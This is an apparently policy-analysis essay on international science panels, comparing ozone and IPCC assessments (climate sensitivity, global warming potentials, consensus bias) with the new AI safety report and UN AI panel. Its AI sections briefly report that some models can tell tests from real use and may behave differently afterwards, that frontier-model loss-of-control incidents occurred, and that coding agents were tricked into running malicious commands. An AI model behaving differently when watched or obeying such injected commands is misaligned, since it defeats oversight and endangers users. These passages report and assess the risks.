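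The range also moved before 2021. In 2007 the IPCC raised the lower end to 2°C and gave a most likely value of about 3°C. In 2013 it lowered that end again and, as Pearce (2013) pointed out, gave no best estimate because the different kinds of evidence did not agree. Studies based on thermometer records tended to give about 2°C, while models and studies of ancient climates gave about 3°C.

Researchers later found a likely reason for the disagreement. Some regions, such as the Southern Ocean, have been slow to warm, so some of the feedbacks there have barely started. Kate Marvel of NASA and colleagues tested the thermometer method on simulated climates whose sensitivity they knew. The method gave an average of 2.3°C, when the true average was 3.1°C. The IPCC had widened its range in 2013 partly because of this flaw, but it was responding to published evidence. It also dropped its best estimate,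 which a panel that mainly wanted to protect a familiar number would be unlikely to do.

The IPCC rounds the range to the nearest half degree, so its return to exactly the 1979 numbers is less of a coincidence than it looks.

### Why the range narrowed when it did

The range for climate sensitivity finally narrowed after a group outside the IPCC, led by Steven Sherwood, combined all the main evidence in 2020. *Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?* (Sherwood and Forest, 2024) describes the method, which estimates how likely the combined evidence would be under each possible value.

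As a simplified example, suppose that three independent kinds of evidence are each three times as likely if the sensitivity is 3°C as they are if it is 1.5°C. None of them alone can rule out 1.5°C, but together they favour 3°C by 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to 1. A panel that only looks for a range covering all three wide ranges would miss the strength of the combined evidence.

Sherwood's group estimated a likely range of 2.6 to 3.9°C for climate sensitivity, about half as wide as the IPCC's 2013 range. Very low values fit poorly with the combined evidence, and very high ones implied more warming since the last ice age than had occurred. The IPCC adopted roughly the same range a year later.

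The IPCC's rules may have kept it from doing this sooner. Sherwood and Forest say IPCC authors are not allowed to do new research, which limited how far they could use statistics to combine other people's findings. The third condition requires this kind of rule. But Sherwood and Forest also say the narrowing came partly from new evidence, so an earlier attempt would have achieved less. Sherwood is also describing the importance of a method his own group used.

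The IPCC also made a more basic change in 2021, which suggests it was not attached to its old methods. It stopped counting climate models' own sensitivities as direct evidence, though it still used models to interpret other data. Those sensitivities had been its main evidence until 2001. By 2021 the newest models' sensitivities varied more than the previous generation's, and about 35% of the new models had sensitivities above 4.5°C. Many of the most sensitive ones also showed more warming since the 1970s than actually occurred.

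The climate sensitivity range is therefore at most a case of mild lock-in. A rule probably delayed a better estimate, but for much of the time that the range persisted, there was no good reason to choose a narrower one. The delay may not have mattered much to policy. Hausfather reports research finding that a sensitivity close to 2°C would give the world only about ten more years to reach net-zero emissions.

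Critics have a better case against the concept of climate sensitivity than against its estimated range. Scientists usually define it to exclude slow changes in ice sheets and vegetation. Scientific American reported in 2013 that James Hansen and others wanted a broader measure that included them. Sherwood and Forest warn that the usual measure also leaves out the risk that warming forests and soils release more carbon, as well as other possible tipping points. A government that treated the range as a measure of the whole danger would underestimate that danger, even if the range were accurate.

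### One number for every gas

In the late 1980s some governments, especially the American one, wanted a climate treaty to cover several greenhouse gases at once. They needed a way to compare a tonne of methane with a tonne of carbon dioxide. The IPCC's 1990 report gave them the global warming potential (GWP):

GWP over *H* years = heat trapped by 1 kg of the gas over *H* years ÷ heat trapped by 1 kg of carbon dioxide over *H* years

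The choice of *H* matters a great deal for methane, which lasts only about 12 years in the air. Most of its heating comes early, while carbon dioxide keeps trapping heat for centuries. A longer period therefore makes methane look less important.

The IPCC's scientists knew this. Their 1990 report, as quoted by Lahn, gave figures for three periods "as candidates for discussion". Lahn says policymakers then quickly treated the measure as an unambiguous fact about the climate. That may be a little unfair to the negotiators, since a United Nations note set out some of the problems for them. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission targets for industrialised countries, used GWPs to add the gases together, and the 100-year version became standard. Traders also use it to work out what a cut in methane is worth in carbon credits.

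Suppose a government can afford only one of three projects. Two of them would each prevent a million tonnes of methane from escaping, one from gas wells and the other from cattle. The third would prevent 50 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from power stations. With the IPCC's values from 2021, the projects compare like this:

| Project | Multiplier over 20 years | Worth over 20 years | Multiplier over 100 years | Worth over 100 years |
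|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas wells | 82.5 | 82.5 million tonnes | 29.8 | 29.8 million tonnes |
| Cattle | 79.7 | 79.7 million tonnes | 27.0 | 27.0 million tonnes |
| Power stations | 1 | 50 million tonnes | 1 | 50 million tonnes |

(The amounts are in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Methane from gas wells scores slightly higher because it eventually turns into carbon dioxide that would otherwise have stayed underground.)

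Both methane projects rank above the power stations over 20 years, but well below them over 100. The methane multipliers are uncertain by about 26 either way over 20 years and 11 over 100, but the ranking stays the same even at the ends of those ranges. The government's decision depends on whether it cares more about warming over the next two decades or the next century, which science can't settle.

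### Is the 100-year measure locked in?

The Global Warming Potential has persisted, but whether a better option was available depends on what people want it for. Shine, Fuglestvedt and colleagues (2005) noted in *Alternatives to the Global Warming Potential for Comparing Climate Impacts of Emissions* that the measure had attracted many criticisms but kept some favour because it was simple to use. The preprint *The Global Warming Potential is Inconsistent with the Physics of Climate Change* is much harsher, calling it "unphysical, unintuitive, arbitrary". According to the preprint, the scientist who led the 1990 chapter that introduced the measure has expressed the same doubts.

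The measure does particularly badly with steady emissions. If a country keeps the same number of cattle for decades, the methane in the air from its herd levels off, because old methane breaks down about as fast as the cattle add more. The herd then causes little further warming, but the country's running total of carbon dioxide equivalent rises every year as if the methane were piling up.

A newer measure, GWP*, tries to fix this by giving most of the weight to changes in emissions. It multiplies the year's emissions by 0.28 and the change over the previous 20 years by 4.24, adds the two, and multiplies the result by the ordinary 100-year figure. Take two countries whose cattle each emit a million tonnes of methane a year:

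- The first has had the same herd for more than 20 years. Its emissions count as 0.28 × 27, or about 7.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.
- The second had no cattle until this year. Its emissions count as (0.28 + 4.24) × 27, or about 122 million tonnes.

The ordinary measure gives both countries 27 million tonnes. GWP* follows the temperature much more closely, but the second country would surely object to a bill 16 times as high as its neighbour's for the same number of cattle. The IPCC mentions that such measures raise questions of fairness between developed and developing countries.

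Another option is to set separate targets for short-lived and long-lived gases. Governments had a model for this before Kyoto in the Montreal Protocol, which controls different groups of chemicals separately. The drawback is that a country could no longer make up for missing its carbon dioxide target by cutting methane, even when that would be cheaper.

The 100-year measure also has defenders. *New use of global warming potentials to compare cumulative and short-lived climate*, a summary from the British research project SMURPHS, reports that the measure is a good guide to how much different gases will have warmed the planet 20 to 40 years after people emit them, a shorter period than the measure's name suggests.

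The IPCC doesn't recommend any one measure for combining greenhouse gases, because the right one depends on the purpose. But it has found clear faults in using the usual 100-year measure to limit temperature, which is the Paris Agreement's aim. Two paths with the same emissions in 100-year units rarely lead to the same temperature. On paths with an even chance of staying below 2°C, the difference could be as much as 0.17°C, about a fifth of the warming still to come. Many countries state their 2030 targets only in these combined units, so nobody can tell exactly how much warming to expect from those targets.

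The 100-year measure therefore meets the second condition for this purpose. It probably also meets the third, because countries have set targets and traders have priced credits in its units, and any replacement would make some of them worse off. The evidence that this explains the delay is circumstantial, and scientists' failure to agree on a single replacement must also have contributed.

If this is lock-in, it is mostly in the treaties. The IPCC has updated its figures and published alternatives. Governments made one partial correction in the Paris rules by asking countries to report each gas separately, which lets scientists calculate the effect of current emissions accurately.

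Something similar could happen with AI. The EU's code of practice asks companies to use "state of the art" methods to model the risks of their systems, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* finds no consensus on what those are. A provisional method could become standard simply because companies need one to comply.

### Do consensus reports understate the danger?

A panel can also mislead by what it leaves out. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint, so they want more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a mild one. Critics who accuse them of alarmism push them the same way. Brysse and colleagues suspect the effect is stronger in groups that write assessments than in individual scientists.

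Their best example is the sea-level forecast in the IPCC's 2007 report. Satellites had shown parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet changing much faster than the models simulated. The authors had at least four options:

- They could use the models anyway and warn readers about them.
- They could present several rough estimates and discuss how credible each one was.
- They could describe their forecast as a probable minimum.
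- They could assume that the flow of ice into the sea would hardly speed up, and say so.

They chose the last option and forecast a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates of up to two metres. Several IPCC authors said in interviews that they had made the best judgment they could with the information they had. Some newer research had also missed the deadline for inclusion, so the IPCC's rules explain part of the omission. This example alone does not show lock-in, because a choice made in one report doesn't show that the framing persisted.

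The 2001 report also underestimated sea level rise. It predicted less than 2 millimetres a year, but the sea rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic sea ice shrank faster than the models predicted. None of the IPCC's projections up to then had included the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

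But some early predictions were too high. Over the 25 years to 2009, the world warmed by about 0.19°C per decade, well below the 0.3°C that the IPCC had predicted in 1990. The Montreal Protocol may explain part of the gap, since it cut CFCs, which are greenhouse gases. Roger Pielke found in 2008 that the 1990 report had also overestimated sea level rise, and that the next three reports, taken together, were about right on temperature.

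Brysse and colleagues mention these results, and admit that they had only a few forecasts to examine. They also describe a false alarm in 1992, when NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The weather was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf, and a spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". The episode shows that scientists sometimes overstate a danger, and why they might be more careful afterwards.

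Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse's team that climate scientists' own best guesses for many scenarios were worse than those in the IPCC's reports. If true, this would confirm the sceptics' worry that a panel's agreement hides what its members really think. But Shanklin's own field was ozone. A better test would be to ask each chapter's authors privately for their estimates before they met.

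Alexis Berg, a climate researcher at Harvard, rejects the broader claim that scientists badly underestimated climate change. In Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, Berg says scientists' projections have been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s. Both views can be right, because Berg means the overall pace of change, while the clearest underestimates concern particular effects such as melting ice.

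The climate sensitivity range also tests the theory. If the IPCC had always leaned towards mild estimates, better evidence should have raised both ends of the range. In 2021 the lower end rose by one degree, but the upper end fell by half a degree. The old range had extended too far in both directions, though more so at the mild end.

Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argue in *The Limits of Consensus* that emphasizing consensus draws attention to the expected outcome, so policymakers fix on that number and overlook the extremes. This criticism applies whether estimates err high or low. The 2021 IPCC report gives a best estimate of 3°C for climate sensitivity but leaves about a one-in-twenty chance of more than 5°C, and a government planning sea walls needs to know both.

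### Which framings changed, and how

The ozone, climate and biodiversity bodies changed their framings at very different speeds:

| Framing | How long it lasted | How it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone: study one pollutant at a time | From the early 1970s to about 1985 | Scientists widened the scope themselves, in an assessment that governments did not have to approve |
| Climate: a sensitivity of 1.5 to 4.5°C | From 1979 to 2021, apart from the higher lower end of 2007 to 2013 | An outside group combined the evidence, and the IPCC adopted a similar range a year later |
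| Climate: the 100-year GWP | Since the 1990s | Still standard, though countries now also report each gas separately |
| Biodiversity: "nature's benefits to people" | From 2013 to 2017 | Governments agreed on a new term at a plenary |

The sceptics predicted that looser groups would change their terms sooner than intergovernmental panels. The ozone assessment of 1985 and the sensitivity study of 2020 support this prediction. IPBES doesn't, because its member governments changed its wording in four years, though the change was to a label and wasn't required by new evidence about nature.

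Whether an early framing stuck seems to have depended more on how much people had built on it than on who had to approve a change. Few targets or contracts relied on the phrase "nature's benefits", whereas national climate plans use the 100-year measure. Governments quickly revised even binding commitments under the ozone treaty, but its review clause had required governments to reassess them.

Founding the IPCC later would probably not have produced a better way to compare gases. Its scientists already knew in 1990 that the time period used for the comparison was a choice, and no later discovery has made one period the right one. Negotiators who wanted a single target for several gases would have needed a conversion rate even without the IPCC. The IPCC's authority may have made its provisional figures look more settled than they were, but a national agency might have supplied only one figure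 instead of three.

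## How AI differs from ozone and climate

When governments founded the IPCC in 1988, climate scientists knew what was causing warming, and their estimate of how much to expect had barely changed in nine years. AI experts agree on less. Their level of agreement varies by risk, so it helps to consider misuse, loss of control and effects on work separately.

### What experts agree on at the end of 2026

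Experts agree more about misuse, the deliberate use of AI to do harm, than about the other two. The 2026 International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) found growing evidence of real-world harm, including cyberattacks in which the attackers used AI. The amount of harm is harder to measure. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025, about twice as much as in 2022, but that total includes crimes committed without AI.

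Forecasts of future cybercrime losses vary widely. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the institute's survey from May and June 2026, in which the median expert expected reported losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI advances slowly and $70 billion if it advances rapidly. So experts expected losses to more than double even with slow progress in AI, and to be about 50% higher still with rapid progress.

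Loss of control means that an AI system operates beyond anyone's control, and that regaining control is very difficult or impossible. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the 2026 report found that some experts consider this implausible while others think it likely enough to matter. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant ways. The Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* explains that AI agents couldn't yet act on their own for long enough to cause a loss of control, though that was changing quickly.

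That was in February. By September, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* also mentions recent cybersecurity incidents "involving loss of control of frontier models". People evidently regained control, so these incidents show that temporary loss of control can happen, but not how likely an irreversible loss is.

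Bengio and colleagues found no effect of AI on overall employment so far, but they did find falling demand for early-career workers in some occupations, such as writing. Economists disagree substantially about how many jobs AI will displace in the long run.

Experts agree least about what to do. Singapore convened AI safety researchers in May 2026, and the Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the research problems they considered most urgent, which are easier to agree on than rules. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers at leading AI companies asked the US government in July to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. People can want tools for slowing down without agreeing on when to use them.

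In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development. In the summer of 2024, 54% of more than 4,200 researchers told University College London that AI had more benefits than risks, and only 9% said the risks outnumbered the benefits, according to Tech Brew (2025). Researchers may have grown more worried in between, but these surveys can't show it because their questions differed. Someone who expects AI to do more good than harm can still want it to arrive more slowly.

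The wording of a survey can also affect who answers it. *Scientific American*'s "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks" describes a survey in which half the respondents gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, was one of roughly 20,000 people invited, but he declined because he thought many of the questions assumed the point of view of people who fear extinction. If others like him also declined, the result overstates how worried the field was.

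### Whose forecasts to believe

Experts also disagree about how soon AI will be powerful enough to cause the worst harms. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that this had happened. If it did happen, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039, while superforecasters expected it in 2047.

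The leaders of AI companies expect something like it much sooner. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer who is himself on the institute's panel, checked 18 months of predictions against what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected in six months mostly took between six and 18 months.

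Experts' forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Their median answer was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, about 28 years early, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. An AI panel that reported the typical expert view in 2024 would have told governments that such a result was about three decades away.

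This is a good reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, but it doesn't show by how much. The institute's definition is demanding, because AI could be far better than people at mathematics and programming and still fall short in law or nursing administration for years. And as Todd points out, most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

Even if every expert came to accept the average view, much of the uncertainty would remain. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), who ran the panel's first surveys, found that disagreement between experts made up only about half of the variation in their forecasts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty.

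### Is AI at its Villach stage?

In *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, the OECD post discussed earlier, the comparison with the Villach climate meetings is mainly about attention. It suggests that people may one day regard the release of ChatGPT, or the Bletchley summit, as AI's "Villach" moment, and says that whichever it was, the moment has passed. That seems right as far as attention goes. It is less convincing about what experts agree on:

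| | Climate, Villach 1985 | AI misuse, 2026 | Loss of control, 2026 | Effects on work, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the hazard possible? | Yes | Yes | Some experts call it implausible | Yes |
| Has anyone observed harm? | No | Yes | Limited incidents only | Some, among people starting their careers |
| How large will it be? | 1.5 to 4.5°C for doubled carbon dioxide | Very uncertain | Experts differ enormously | Economists disagree |
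| What to do? | More research, and perhaps a treaty | Agreement mainly on research | Agreement mainly on research | Not settled |

People have already seen harm from AI misuse, whereas the scientists at the 1985 Villach climate conference were mostly predicting future harm. But experts are much less sure how large the worst AI harms could be than climate scientists were about warming in 1985. The top of the 1985 range for warming was three times the bottom. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% if AI advances slowly and 1% if it advances rapidly. That is more than a twelvefold difference, before counting any disagreement between experts. For 2100, the figures were 2% and 10%.

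Research on loss of control is at an earlier stage than climate science was at Villach. The Singapore document probably most resembles the 1977 ozone research plan, in which scientists agreed on what to investigate before anyone had detected damage. UNEP set up its ozone committee that same year, so governments have begun an international assessment at about this stage before. However, AI researchers have no equivalent of the chemical reaction that the 1977 scientists could write down.

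### No settled theory of the harm

Two short equations explained how CFCs would destroy ozone. Charney's group could start from the 4 watts per square metre of heating caused by doubling CO2 and estimate about 3°C of warming. Both theories were incomplete, as the ozone hole showed in the case of CFCs, but scientists could use them to decide what to measure and roughly what to expect.

Engineers have methods for dangers that they can't observe in advance. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used one in its Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* takes as a starting point. A much simplified version goes like this:

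1. Start with an accident, such as a reactor core overheating.
2. List the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose the only one is that the main pump and the backup pump both fail.
3. Estimate how often each fails, say once in 100 years of operation for the main pump, and one time in 100 that somebody needs it for the backup.
4. Multiply. If the failures are independent, the core overheats about once in 10,000 years.

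For AI, the second step is the obstacle. A general-purpose system can do too many things in too many settings for anyone to list the ways it might fail. It can also fail in ways that hide the error. Chlorine reacts with ozone the same way whether or not scientists are observing it, but some AI models can tell a test from real use, according to Bengio and colleagues. A model that behaves well in a test may therefore behave differently afterwards.

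This is the strongest argument for waiting, at least before a panel puts a number on the largest risks. People could give an early panel's figure the same authority as the climate sensitivity range, without any of the physics behind that range. But nobody knows when, or whether, a theory will arrive. Companies and regulators are already choosing methods, and a panel could explain where those methods fail without needing a theory.

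### Companies hold the evidence

AI companies hold much of the important evidence about the risks of their own products, whereas scientists could measure the ozone over Antarctica without permission from CFC manufacturers.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had unusually good access to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. That may well be true, and publishing the evidence might even have been dangerous, but outside scientists still have to take the conclusions largely on trust. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several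 plausible interpretations, so a second opinion would be useful.

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* points out that researchers submitted more than 25,000 papers to NeurIPS in 2025, yet there was very little evidence on something as basic as what people use AI models for. The OECD post cites a review that found major developers published almost no information about their models' effects.

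On balance, this favours founding a panel early. Waiting helps if evidence is building up in journals, but time alone gives companies no reason to publish their secrets. However, the CFC studies of 1979 went badly wrong when companies had no reason yet to help, and an early AI panel with no rules behind it could go wrong in the same way.

### How fast the subject changes

METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task that it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the tasks that AI can do become about ten times as long between one yearly report and the next.

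A report is also out of date when it appears, because its writers have to stop reading before it is published. The table shows how much the time horizon would have grown since they stopped. For comparison, the last column uses METR's older estimate of one doubling every seven months.

| Time since the writers stopped reading | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (the report comes out) | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
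| 15 months (the next yearly report comes out) | 18 times | 4.4 times |
| 6 years (about the gap between IPCC reports) | 1 million times | 1,200 times |

The last row is arithmetic, not a forecast, since hardly any trend lasts for 20 doublings. But it shows why an AI panel couldn't run on the IPCC's timetable. At the rate the world warmed in the 25 years to 2009, six years adds only about 0.12°C, so most of a six-year-old IPCC report would still be true.

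ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%. If the 3.6-month estimate is equally reliable, the tenfold yearly increase could be anywhere from 8-fold to 13-fold. The time horizons themselves were much less certain, and could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

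The meaning of the figure is less clear, because a tenfold increase in task length is not a fixed amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

The measure also covers mostly software. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and warned that progress in other areas may not have sped up as much. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on real work inside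 OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times longer than those the companies observed, and OpenAI's had grown far more slowly than the trend implied.

The tenfold change probably applies most to risks that depend on programming, such as cyberattacks, and least to effects on employment, which also depend on how quickly offices reorganise. A panel might need to update its account of cyberattacks several times a year but could update its chapter on jobs less often.

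The pace may also change. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on an earlier METR update, estimated growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold afterwards, and predicted that it would slow again in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet. One reason may be that AI now helps to build AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's study of Anthropic, which found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast). According to the study, AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

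The speed of AI development is the best reason to found a panel early, because firm evidence about a model often arrives after its makers have replaced it. But that speed also makes early measures outdated sooner. In March 2025, the best models had a time horizon of about an hour, so a panel that set eight hours as the threshold for an exceptionally dangerous system would have sounded cautious. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. A treaty using the eight-hour threshold would have covered ordinary commercial products within two years.

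### Many risks with little in common

CFCs did one main kind of damage, while climate change does many kinds that share a cause, and scientists can relate most of them to a rise in temperature. AI's possible harms have no such common measure. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, people who expected a major AI disaster most often thought of errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks. Military systems came next, then transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon. An engineer who understands why a power grid failed may know nothing useful about autonomous weapons, and neither subject has much to do with how AI affects young writers' chances of finding work.

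Biodiversity is a closer comparison to AI than ozone or climate, and the history of IPBES suggests that waiting doesn't make such a subject easier to divide up. AI researchers are already taking sides. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) describes an online debate that has begun to turn tribal, with people using "doomer" and "accelerationist" as insults.

Because the risks of AI vary so much, any single founding date also looks arbitrary. A panel would have plenty of evidence to review on cyberattacks, a good deal on early-career jobs, and much less on loss of control. If governments waited until experts agreed about loss of control, they would also delay assessing harms that people already suffer. If they started now, though, they would have to avoid giving every risk the same kind of chapter and headline number, because the evidence is so uneven.

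### Rivals want the technology

No government thought the balance of power depended on ozone-depleting chemicals. Oil and coal matter far more to governments, which is one reason they have done less about climate change than about ozone. AI has even greater strategic importance, because the United States and China each see a lead in it as a source of military and economic strength.

American policy shows how this affects the discussion of risk. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris said the priority was to "consider and address the full spectrum of AI risk". At the Paris summit in 2025, her successor, J.D. Vance, said he had come "to talk about AI opportunity". In June 2026 the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. If even using a model is a matter of export control, foreign scientists are unlikely to be allowed to inspect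 one.

Officials who favour the AI race can also fear it. In the Institute for Security and Technology's survey of American national security practitioners, 61% put the chance of an AI catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for pushing to maintain American leadership. If that threshold was the most risk they would accept, the majority thought the race was already too dangerous. One respondent still expected safety to "continue to occupy a back seat".

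Waiting would probably make rivalry between governments a bigger problem for an AI panel. Governments that distrust each other will nominate loyal experts and fight over the wording, and they are unlikely to trust each other more once the technology is more powerful. Governments founded UNSCEAR, the UN's scientific committee on radiation, in 1955, when the United States and the Soviet Union were both testing hydrogen bombs. It could work partly because it kept to radiation levels and their effects, and because fallout from either side's bombs came down on both.

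## What the first AI panels have done so far

Two international bodies already assess AI for governments, and Yoshua Bengio helps to lead both. One is a loose group of experts that grew out of the Bletchley summit and writes the International AI Safety Report. The other is the UN AI Panel, which has a formal mandate from the General Assembly. The Assembly appointed the panel's members over American objections.

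### The safety report

The experts were able to publish an interim version six months after the summit partly because governments had settled so little in advance. The report has no founding treaty and no plenary of member states. Britain provided the secretariat, and the writers decide the final text.

Many sceptics of early panels would prefer a loose body like this, and so far its experts have been able to change their emphasis quickly. Bengio discussed the second full edition with ministers on 20 February 2026. According to dig.watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), he picked out a risk that had grown since the 2025 edition, the rise of AI agents that can work for long periods, use login details and the internet, and interact with one another, which leaves people with less oversight.

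This loose arrangement has drawbacks. The experts cover the risks of general-purpose AI, so they have little to tell a health ministry that wants to know whether a diagnostic tool works. Governments also made no commitments, so they can presumably stop supporting the report as easily as they started.

### Forty experts and a vote

The UN took longer to set up its scientific panel on AI. Governments promised the panel in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital technology, and the General Assembly created it on 26 August 2025 with resolution 79/325. The panel reports every year without prescribing policy, and can publish shorter "thematic briefs" when it sees a need.

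Governments kept military AI out of the AI panel's remit. The panel can describe how criminals might use a model to find flaws in software, or how companies might use it to find and fix them, but not how an army might use the same model. UNSCEAR could compare fallout with X-rays because the Soviet Union had failed in 1955 to get military and civilian radiation treated separately. Governments set the AI panel's limit before it had any members, and the panel can't change it by itself.

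Governments argued more about their own influence over the panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to have a light role in guiding the panel and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any such channel for government influence. The United States had pushed for an intergovernmental panel on climate in the 1980s, and the developing countries' position on AI was closer to that earlier US position than to the rich countries' position in 2025.

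Nearly everyone wanted to keep technology companies at a distance, but four of the panel's forty members have their main job at a big American technology company. Governments couldn't agree on detailed principles, so they adopted what Oweke calls a vague resolution, which didn't specify how the panel's rules of procedure would be decided. In the IPCC and IPBES, a plenary of member states decides those rules.

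Several UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the panel's forty seats, and Secretary-General António Guterres submitted a list to the General Assembly. The dig.watch article *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 for three years, by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 UN members didn't vote. Ukraine supported the panel and objected only to a possible conflict of interest involving an expert whom Russia had nominated.

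Desmarais reports in *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* that Lauren Lovelace, the American representative, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Lovelace wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The panel has no power to regulate, so the American objection is aimed at the wrong body. But the worry isn't far-fetched, because the panel's reports feed into the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum for governments, and many advocates of early panels hope that assessment will lead to rules.

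American opposition harms the panel less than it would harm the IPCC, because no government has to approve the panel's text. Two American academics joined the panel despite the opposition. It may matter more when the panel asks for evidence, since many of the companies that hold that evidence are American.

### The report of July 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026, less than four months after the members first met. The IPCC took 21 months from its first session to its first report. The AI panel prepared its report in one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online.

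The haste shows in places. The panel says in the summary that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but in the chapter on the economy it gives a figure of roughly 60% for the United States alone, compared with 1940.

The panel's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It sorted its findings into seven domains:

| Domain | One of the findings |
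|---|---|
| AI science, advances and trajectories | By one study, the length of software task that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | In a Turkish trial with nearly 1,000 pupils, a standard chatbot improved practice results by 48%, but pupils who had relied on it did worse in a later test |
| Economics | Employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI fell by about 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect |
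| Security, systems and environment | Attackers could trick widely used coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts |
| Human rights, information and democracy | False claims by persuasive AI models convinced people as well as true ones did |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | Machine translation for Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, has turned smallpox into syphilis |
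| Management, governance and reliability | More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, but people rarely measure whether they work |

This scope is much broader than the safety report's. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes, for example, how AI helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The screening prevented blindness because an existing network of clinics could treat the patients it found. A government without an AI industry can use a finding like that, whatever its view of the risk of human extinction from AI.

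The panel's mandate also includes documenting disagreement, which it did unevenly. It was thorough on the economy, reporting both that some economists expect AI to raise productivity by less than 1% over ten years and that, in one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold and wages fall sharply. It explained that forecasts differ because people make different assumptions about how fast firms adopt AI and what new work appears.

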